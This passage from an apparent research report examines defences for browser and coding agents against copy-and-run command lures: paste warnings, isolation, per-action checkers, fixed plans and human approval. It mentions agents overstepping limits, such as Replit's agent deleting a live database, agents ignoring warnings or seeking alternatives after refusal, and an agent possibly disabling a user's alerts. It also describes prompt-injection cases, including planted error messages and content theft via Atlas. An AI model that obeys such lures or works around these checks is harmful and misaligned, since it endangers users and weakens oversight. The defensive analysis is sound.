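The rule suits a browser agent well. An agent that compares prices or books travel doesn't need to run system commands, so it can refuse every request to run one and almost never hinder its user's task. It also doesn't have to judge whether a page is genuine, which agents often get wrong. The rule would need to cover advice as well as actions, since an agent with no terminal could still tell its user to paste the command.

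The rule is untrue for software developers, though, because genuine documentation often asks readers to install a program by pasting a command. The fake guides to Claude Code and Gemini CLI worked by imitating these instructions. A coding agent that refused all such commands couldn't set up many ordinary projects, but one that accepts them as routine is exposed to attacks like Hall and Engelbrecht's planted error message.

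A coding agent therefore has to tell malicious commands from genuine ones, and the rarity of malicious ones makes this difficult. If m is the share of commands that are malicious, d the share of those that the agent flags, and f the share of genuine commands that it flags by mistake, then:

P(malicious | flagged) = m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

Suppose one command in 1,000 is malicious, and the agent flags 90% of malicious commands and 1% of genuine ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be correct, and a developer might soon ignore them. A browser agent rarely encounters a genuine request to run a command. If half of the requests it encountered were malicious, about 99% of its alarms would be correct at the same detection rates.

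Apple is more flexible and advises people to paste a command only if they are certain what it does and where it came from. A coding agent can follow some of this advice, since it can analyse a command better than most people can. But in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, the command only fetched further instructions, so analysing it would have revealed little. Checking where a command came from means comparing the page with the publisher's real site, and attackers design fake documentation to pass as that site.

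Developers could also give agents a narrower rule, that passing a human check never requires running a command. This rule would work for both browser agents and coding agents and would cover the most common form of ClickFix. But it wouldn't cover false installation steps, like those in the malicious OpenClaw skills. No published test appears to have compared how well agents do under these rules.

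### Warnings at the moment of pasting

Microsoft, Apple and Google have each built a warning that appears as the user moves a command from the web page to the terminal, when they may have forgotten any training. Unlike a block on a system tool, a warning lets the user go ahead.

These warnings are triggered by the steps that a person takes. An agent that sends commands directly to a command-line tool, as coding agents usually do, doesn't paste anything into a terminal, so it shouldn't set off the paste warnings. They matter mainly for agents that control a desktop with a mouse, keyboard and clipboard. Nobody appears to have published a test of how an agent responds to any of the three warnings, so their effect on agents can only be inferred from how the warnings work.

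Windows Terminal displays a warning when someone pastes text that runs over several lines. The warning is triggered by the layout of the text, not by what the command would do, so harmless text can set it off too. Microsoft suspects this warning drove attackers to the Run box. If Microsoft is right, the warning worked well enough that attackers switched tools to avoid it. Microsoft gives no figures for how many people the warning stopped.

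An agent that pasted several lines into the Terminal window should set off the same warning. The agent would probably see the warning in its next screenshot and could dismiss it with a click. Its user would see the warning only if they were watching the screen.

**Apple's Terminal alert** arrived with macOS 26.4 in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). It singles out people who rarely use Terminal, according to *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, an unofficial analysis of the launch version by acodega. It doesn't appear for anyone who has opened Terminal in the past 30 days, on Macs with common developer tools, or on Macs set up within the past day. The alert depends on which program the text came from, so even a harmless greeting copied from a browser can trigger it.

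*No Paste for You!* (Wardle, 2026), a security researcher's study of the same feature, found that macOS notifies Apple's security software of each paste. The notification includes the pasted text and identifies the programs it came from and is going to. Apple's software can therefore also inspect a command's contents, and could use them to recognise known malware. Wardle adds that Apple reserves these notifications for its own software, so other security companies can't use them to build a warning designed for agents.

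An agent that copied a command from a browser and pasted it into Terminal would probably trigger the same alert as a person would. But the alert doesn't appear on Macs with developer tools, which a coding agent's computer will nearly always have, or on a newly created virtual Mac during its first day. It would therefore appear mainly for desktop agents on the Macs of people who seldom use Terminal, and those agents could see it on the screen and paste anyway. The block on known malware may protect more agents, because Apple says it covers scripts as well as pasted commands.

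An agent could also weaken the alert for the person who owns the Mac. According to acodega, opening Terminal starts a new 30-day period without alerts, and choosing to paste anyway turns them off permanently. If an agent did either in its user's account, the user might get no warning when they later came across a ClickFix page.

**Chrome's command detection**, which Google announced in October 2026, acts earlier, when someone copies a command to the clipboard. If the command is suspicious, Chrome removes personal information from the copied text, sends the rest to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying online threats, and displays a warning if Safe Browsing classifies the command as dangerous (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*). Google says it acts at this point because the lures move the download out of the browser, where Chrome's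 existing download checks can't reach it (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands*).

The feature works only for people who have turned on Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode, which has about a billion users according to *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026). It checks the command itself, so there is no obvious reason for it to exempt developers, and it could be more useful than Apple's alert on computers where coding agents work.

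If Enhanced Protection is on, an agent using its user's own Chrome should set off this detection when it clicks a fake human check that copies a command. The agent wouldn't have this protection in another browser, in a new Chrome profile with the default settings, or if it read the command on the page without copying it. The warning comes from the browser, not the web page, so it should appear in a screenshot of the whole screen, but an agent that reads only the page's code would probably miss it.

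It is too early to say how well the Chrome warning works even on people. Google says Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer from scams than standard mode, but Pogorelec reports that this figure compares the average number of warnings shown in the two modes. It doesn't measure how many people heeded them.

An agent may see a warning and still carry on, as some agents in ScamWorld did after naming a risk themselves. But the SCAM results suggest that a timely reminder can stop many models before they act, and an alert just before the command runs might do the same. Researchers could test this by showing agents a harmless copy-and-run page with each warning on and off, and counting how many run the command.

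## Whether technical barriers and human approval carry over

Paste warnings leave the decision to whoever is about to run the command. Companies can also set up their computers so that the command fails even if the target tries to run it. Microsoft recommends several such barriers against ClickFix, but some of them depend on steps that only a person takes.

### Barriers on the computer and the network

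The simplest barrier is to remove the tool that the lure tells its target to open. Microsoft explains how administrators can remove the Run box from Windows computers whose users don't need it. This would also obstruct a desktop agent that uses a mouse and keyboard, though the agent might look for another way to run the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. An agent with its own command-line tool never opens the Run box, so removing it neither protects nor hinders that agent.

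A list of approved programs stops unknown software from starting, but ClickFix commands mostly use programs that come with Windows, which such a list would normally include. Microsoft therefore suggests a rule that also checks where the request came from, so that the Run box can't start PowerShell but an administrator can still open it in other ways. This rule wouldn't affect an agent that starts PowerShell through its own software. A company could write a similar rule for the agent, but it would then lose the terminal it needs for its work. Microsoft also suggests letting PowerShell run only signed scripts, but this would interfere with a coding agent's work too, because coding agents constantly write new scripts that nobody has signed.

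Reputation checks act before the target sees any instructions. Microsoft's SmartScreen warns people who open a known ClickFix page in the Edge browser. An agent working in Edge should trigger the same warning, but visitors can click past it, and nobody appears to have tested whether agents do. An agent that fetches pages with a command-line tool bypasses the browser's check. Because these checks restrict websites rather than commands, they barely interfere with the work of an agent that needs a terminal. They are weakest against hacked legitimate sites, which have a good reputation until someone notices the attack.

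Endpoint monitoring looks for signs of attack on a computer once a command starts. It covers an agent's commands as well as a person's, but some of the clues it uses come from human habits. For example, Microsoft searches for signs of ClickFix in the record Windows keeps of commands entered in the Run box, but an agent's command-line tool leaves no entry there. MITRE advises looking for browser activity followed by a command and an outside connection. This works less well for agents because a coding agent does the same thing when it reads a guide and installs a package, so defenders would have to accept more false alarms or loosen the rule.

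Network limits carry over to agents best, because these commands usually have to download something from the attacker. Endpoint monitoring failed to stop many ClickFix commands, so Microsoft's researchers began automatically extracting the attackers' web addresses from the commands and blocking them. This stops the download whether a person or an agent ran the command, though a blocklist is always somewhat behind the attackers. If an agent has a narrow job, a company can allow it to reach only a short list of addresses, which most people would find too restrictive for themselves. This is harder with coding agents, which need public code-sharing sites that attackers also use.

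### Isolation and fewer permissions

An agent can often work on a computer that holds none of its user's files or passwords, which few people could do in their own jobs. Embrace The Red recommends isolating the agent's machine, along with network limits and monitoring, but warns that people often forget about the passwords, access keys or source code that the machine may still hold.

Isolation also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products and found that 16 let users limit where the agent could act. These limits tend to loosen as users click "always allow", and nothing tightens them again.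 The review attributes the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox with overly broad access.

The simplest protection is to give the agent a terminal only when its task needs one. An agent that books travel doesn't, and withholding the terminal reduces the second factor in the formula for harm to zero. A coding agent can't work without a terminal, so it has to rely on isolation and on checks of each command.

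An agent inside the user's everyday browser has little isolation. It has the same access to data and credentials as the user, according to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). *Mind the Web* (2025) reports that agents built as browser extensions automatically get access to the accounts the user is logged in to.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared what seven browsers let their agents do. They focused on the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content in the same browser. On their own test websites, Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet could read content that a page had embedded from a different site. In Atlas, they also got a malicious page to steal such content through the agent. Gemini, Claude and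 Comet met the conditions for this attack, but the researchers didn't find a prompt injection that worked on them.

In its summary of the study, the University of Washington says that browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox's AI mode was the least risky and the most limited, because its agent received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. One exception was Copilot in Edge, which couldn't type into pages or read embedded content but was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different sites.

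The study separates what an agent can't do from what its model refuses to do, though it didn't test copy-and-run lures. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow instructions on a test page because of their training, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed. Firefox's agent couldn't act on pages at all. Updates can remove such limits. Gemini couldn't type into pages in the researchers' early experiments, but gained the ability in late January 2026.

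An agent can still be useful with the same-origin policy restored. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) modified an open-source browser to enforce the policy and reported only a small slowdown. That would protect accounts on other websites, but it wouldn't stop a copy-and-run command, which moves from the browser into the operating system.

### Checking each action before it runs

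Developers can also place a check between an agent's decision and its action. Wu and colleagues built one called SUPERVISOR for the agents in their AgentBait study:

1. At the start of a task, the module collects facts from the user's background information, such as an employer's real email address. It also works out from the user's request which actions to permit and how sensitive the information the agent enters may be.
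2. When the agent is about to use a button or form, the module compares the nearby part of the page with those facts. It should notice, for example, if a form sends an application to a slightly different address.
3. A language model judges what the action would really do, since a click can open a page or start a download. The module compares the answer with the permitted actions and checks the sensitivity of any text the agent wants to enter.
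4. If the action fails either comparison, the module blocks it, states the reason and records the decision. Otherwise the agent carries on.

SUPERVISOR cut the attack success rate by 78.1% on average, which would bring it from 67.5% to about 15%. It increased running time by 7.7% and lowered the completion rate on 500 harmless tasks from 81.7% to 79.0%. The next best defence, AGrail, cut attack success by 63.9% and lowered completion to 72.4%. Adding safety advice to the agent's prompt hardly affected completion but gave the weakest protection.

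The module worked about equally well with seven different checking models, including the small Qwen3-8B. In the original attacks, agents often had information that exposed the lie and went ahead anyway. A separate model that only compares the page with that information seems to use it much better, even when the model is small.

But the test suited the module unusually well, because Wu and colleagues had built their attacks around two kinds of inconsistency and then designed SUPERVISOR to look for the same two. They didn't test attackers who adapt to it. Among 50 attacks that got through, some succeeded because the module missed a contradiction on a page full of text, and others because the user's request was too vague to show what was permitted.

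Nobody has tested SUPERVISOR on an agent with a terminal. A coding agent would have to be allowed to run commands, so the module would need to evaluate each command individually.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages the agent has read or the agent's explanations. The text of a scam page therefore can't directly influence the reviewing model, and neither can a deceived agent's reasons for running a command.

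Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user may create the same ambiguity about consent by asking a coding agent to follow a project's setup instructions.

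Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later prompt injection test run by an outside company. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts without a check and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

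### Fixing the plan in advance

A check has to detect a harmful action when the agent proposes it. In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues instead tried to stop web pages from adding actions, by adapting CaMeL, a security design for text-based agents, to agents that operate a desktop.

A planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before the agent looks at the screen. The program includes alternatives for different situations, such as the browser already being open. A second model examines the screen, but it can only answer questions written into the program, such as where a button is or whether a login page has appeared. Ordinary software runs the program and uses those answers to choose between the alternatives.

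This guarantees that the agent takes only actions that the planner wrote. If the user asks for a summary of an article and the program never opens a terminal, a fake human check can't make the agent open one, even if the agent doesn't recognise the scam. The remaining weakness, according to Foerster and colleagues, is that a page can deceive the screen-reading model and steer the agent into a harmful choice that the plan already allows.

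The guarantee prevents the agent from completing many tasks. Of 109 desktop tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28.4% on a single attempt. The headline figure of 57% counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, so in practice someone would have to pick out the successful attempt. The design also made the models process 1.88 times as much text.

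Better planners may reduce this drawback. GPT-5 did best of nine planning models, succeeding on 12 of 17 tasks, and developers have since released stronger models. But some tasks don't suit the design, however good the planner is. If a user asks an agent to install software by following a website's instructions, the planner can't know the necessary commands without reading the website. It could write a step that runs whatever command the site provides, but an attacker who controlled the site would then control the command.

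### What the user sees when asked to approve

Of the 21 agents that Wang, Li and Tian reviewed, 15 ask the user to approve some actions before taking them. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet proceeds without asking.

Requiring human approval brings back the human weakness that copy-and-run lures exploit. The user may even be easier to deceive than if they had met the lure themselves, because they haven't seen the page and its warning signs, and the request comes from an assistant they trust. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that people who delegate a task shift their attention from whether something is safe to whether it is done. In the dark-pattern experiment described earlier, supervisors did worst on the tasks where the agent, working alone, had paused to ask for help.

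Approval requests often don't give the user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. Even a short, routine-looking command can start a script that does almost anything. Hall and Engelbrecht's planted error message relied on such a command.

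Better information helps, but it doesn't make approval reliable. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke limits the user had set. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
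|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The most effective display linked the request to earlier steps, for example by explaining that an attachment contained data the user had wanted to keep private, but its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. For a copy-and-run lure, a similar display might explain that the command came from a web page the user hadn't mentioned and would download a program. Even with the best display, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, harmful requests are much rarer, so people have less reason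 to stay alert.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the agent's task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who decided on every action allowed about 40% of those seven.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group let through about 60% of the actions, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. They felt no less in control than the other participants. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the results suggest that rules protect people most reliably when they leave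 no decision for later, such as "never run a command from a web page" for a browser agent.

### Approval by habit

Frequent permission requests make people less careful. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but most commands are safe and should be approved, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

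The testers refused the dangerous command in only 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking a person as well as using the automated check would have added almost nothing, because people caught only six commands that the check missed:

(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product that contains the check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk.

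Records of real work show a similar decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer detailed comments. Justified trust could explain some of this, but approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

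Many users eventually stop approval requests from appearing. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a new permission system, found that 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three read them carefully. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. If an agent that doesn't ask for approval has a terminal and complies with a copy-and-run lure, the user may never get the chance to refuse.

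People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject some plans because they are poor rather than dangerous. Approving a plan would offer more protection in Foerster and colleagues' design, because the agent can't add steps afterwards. But the plans in that design are programs that averaged 213 lines, so most users would need a summary, which might leave out a step they would have refused.
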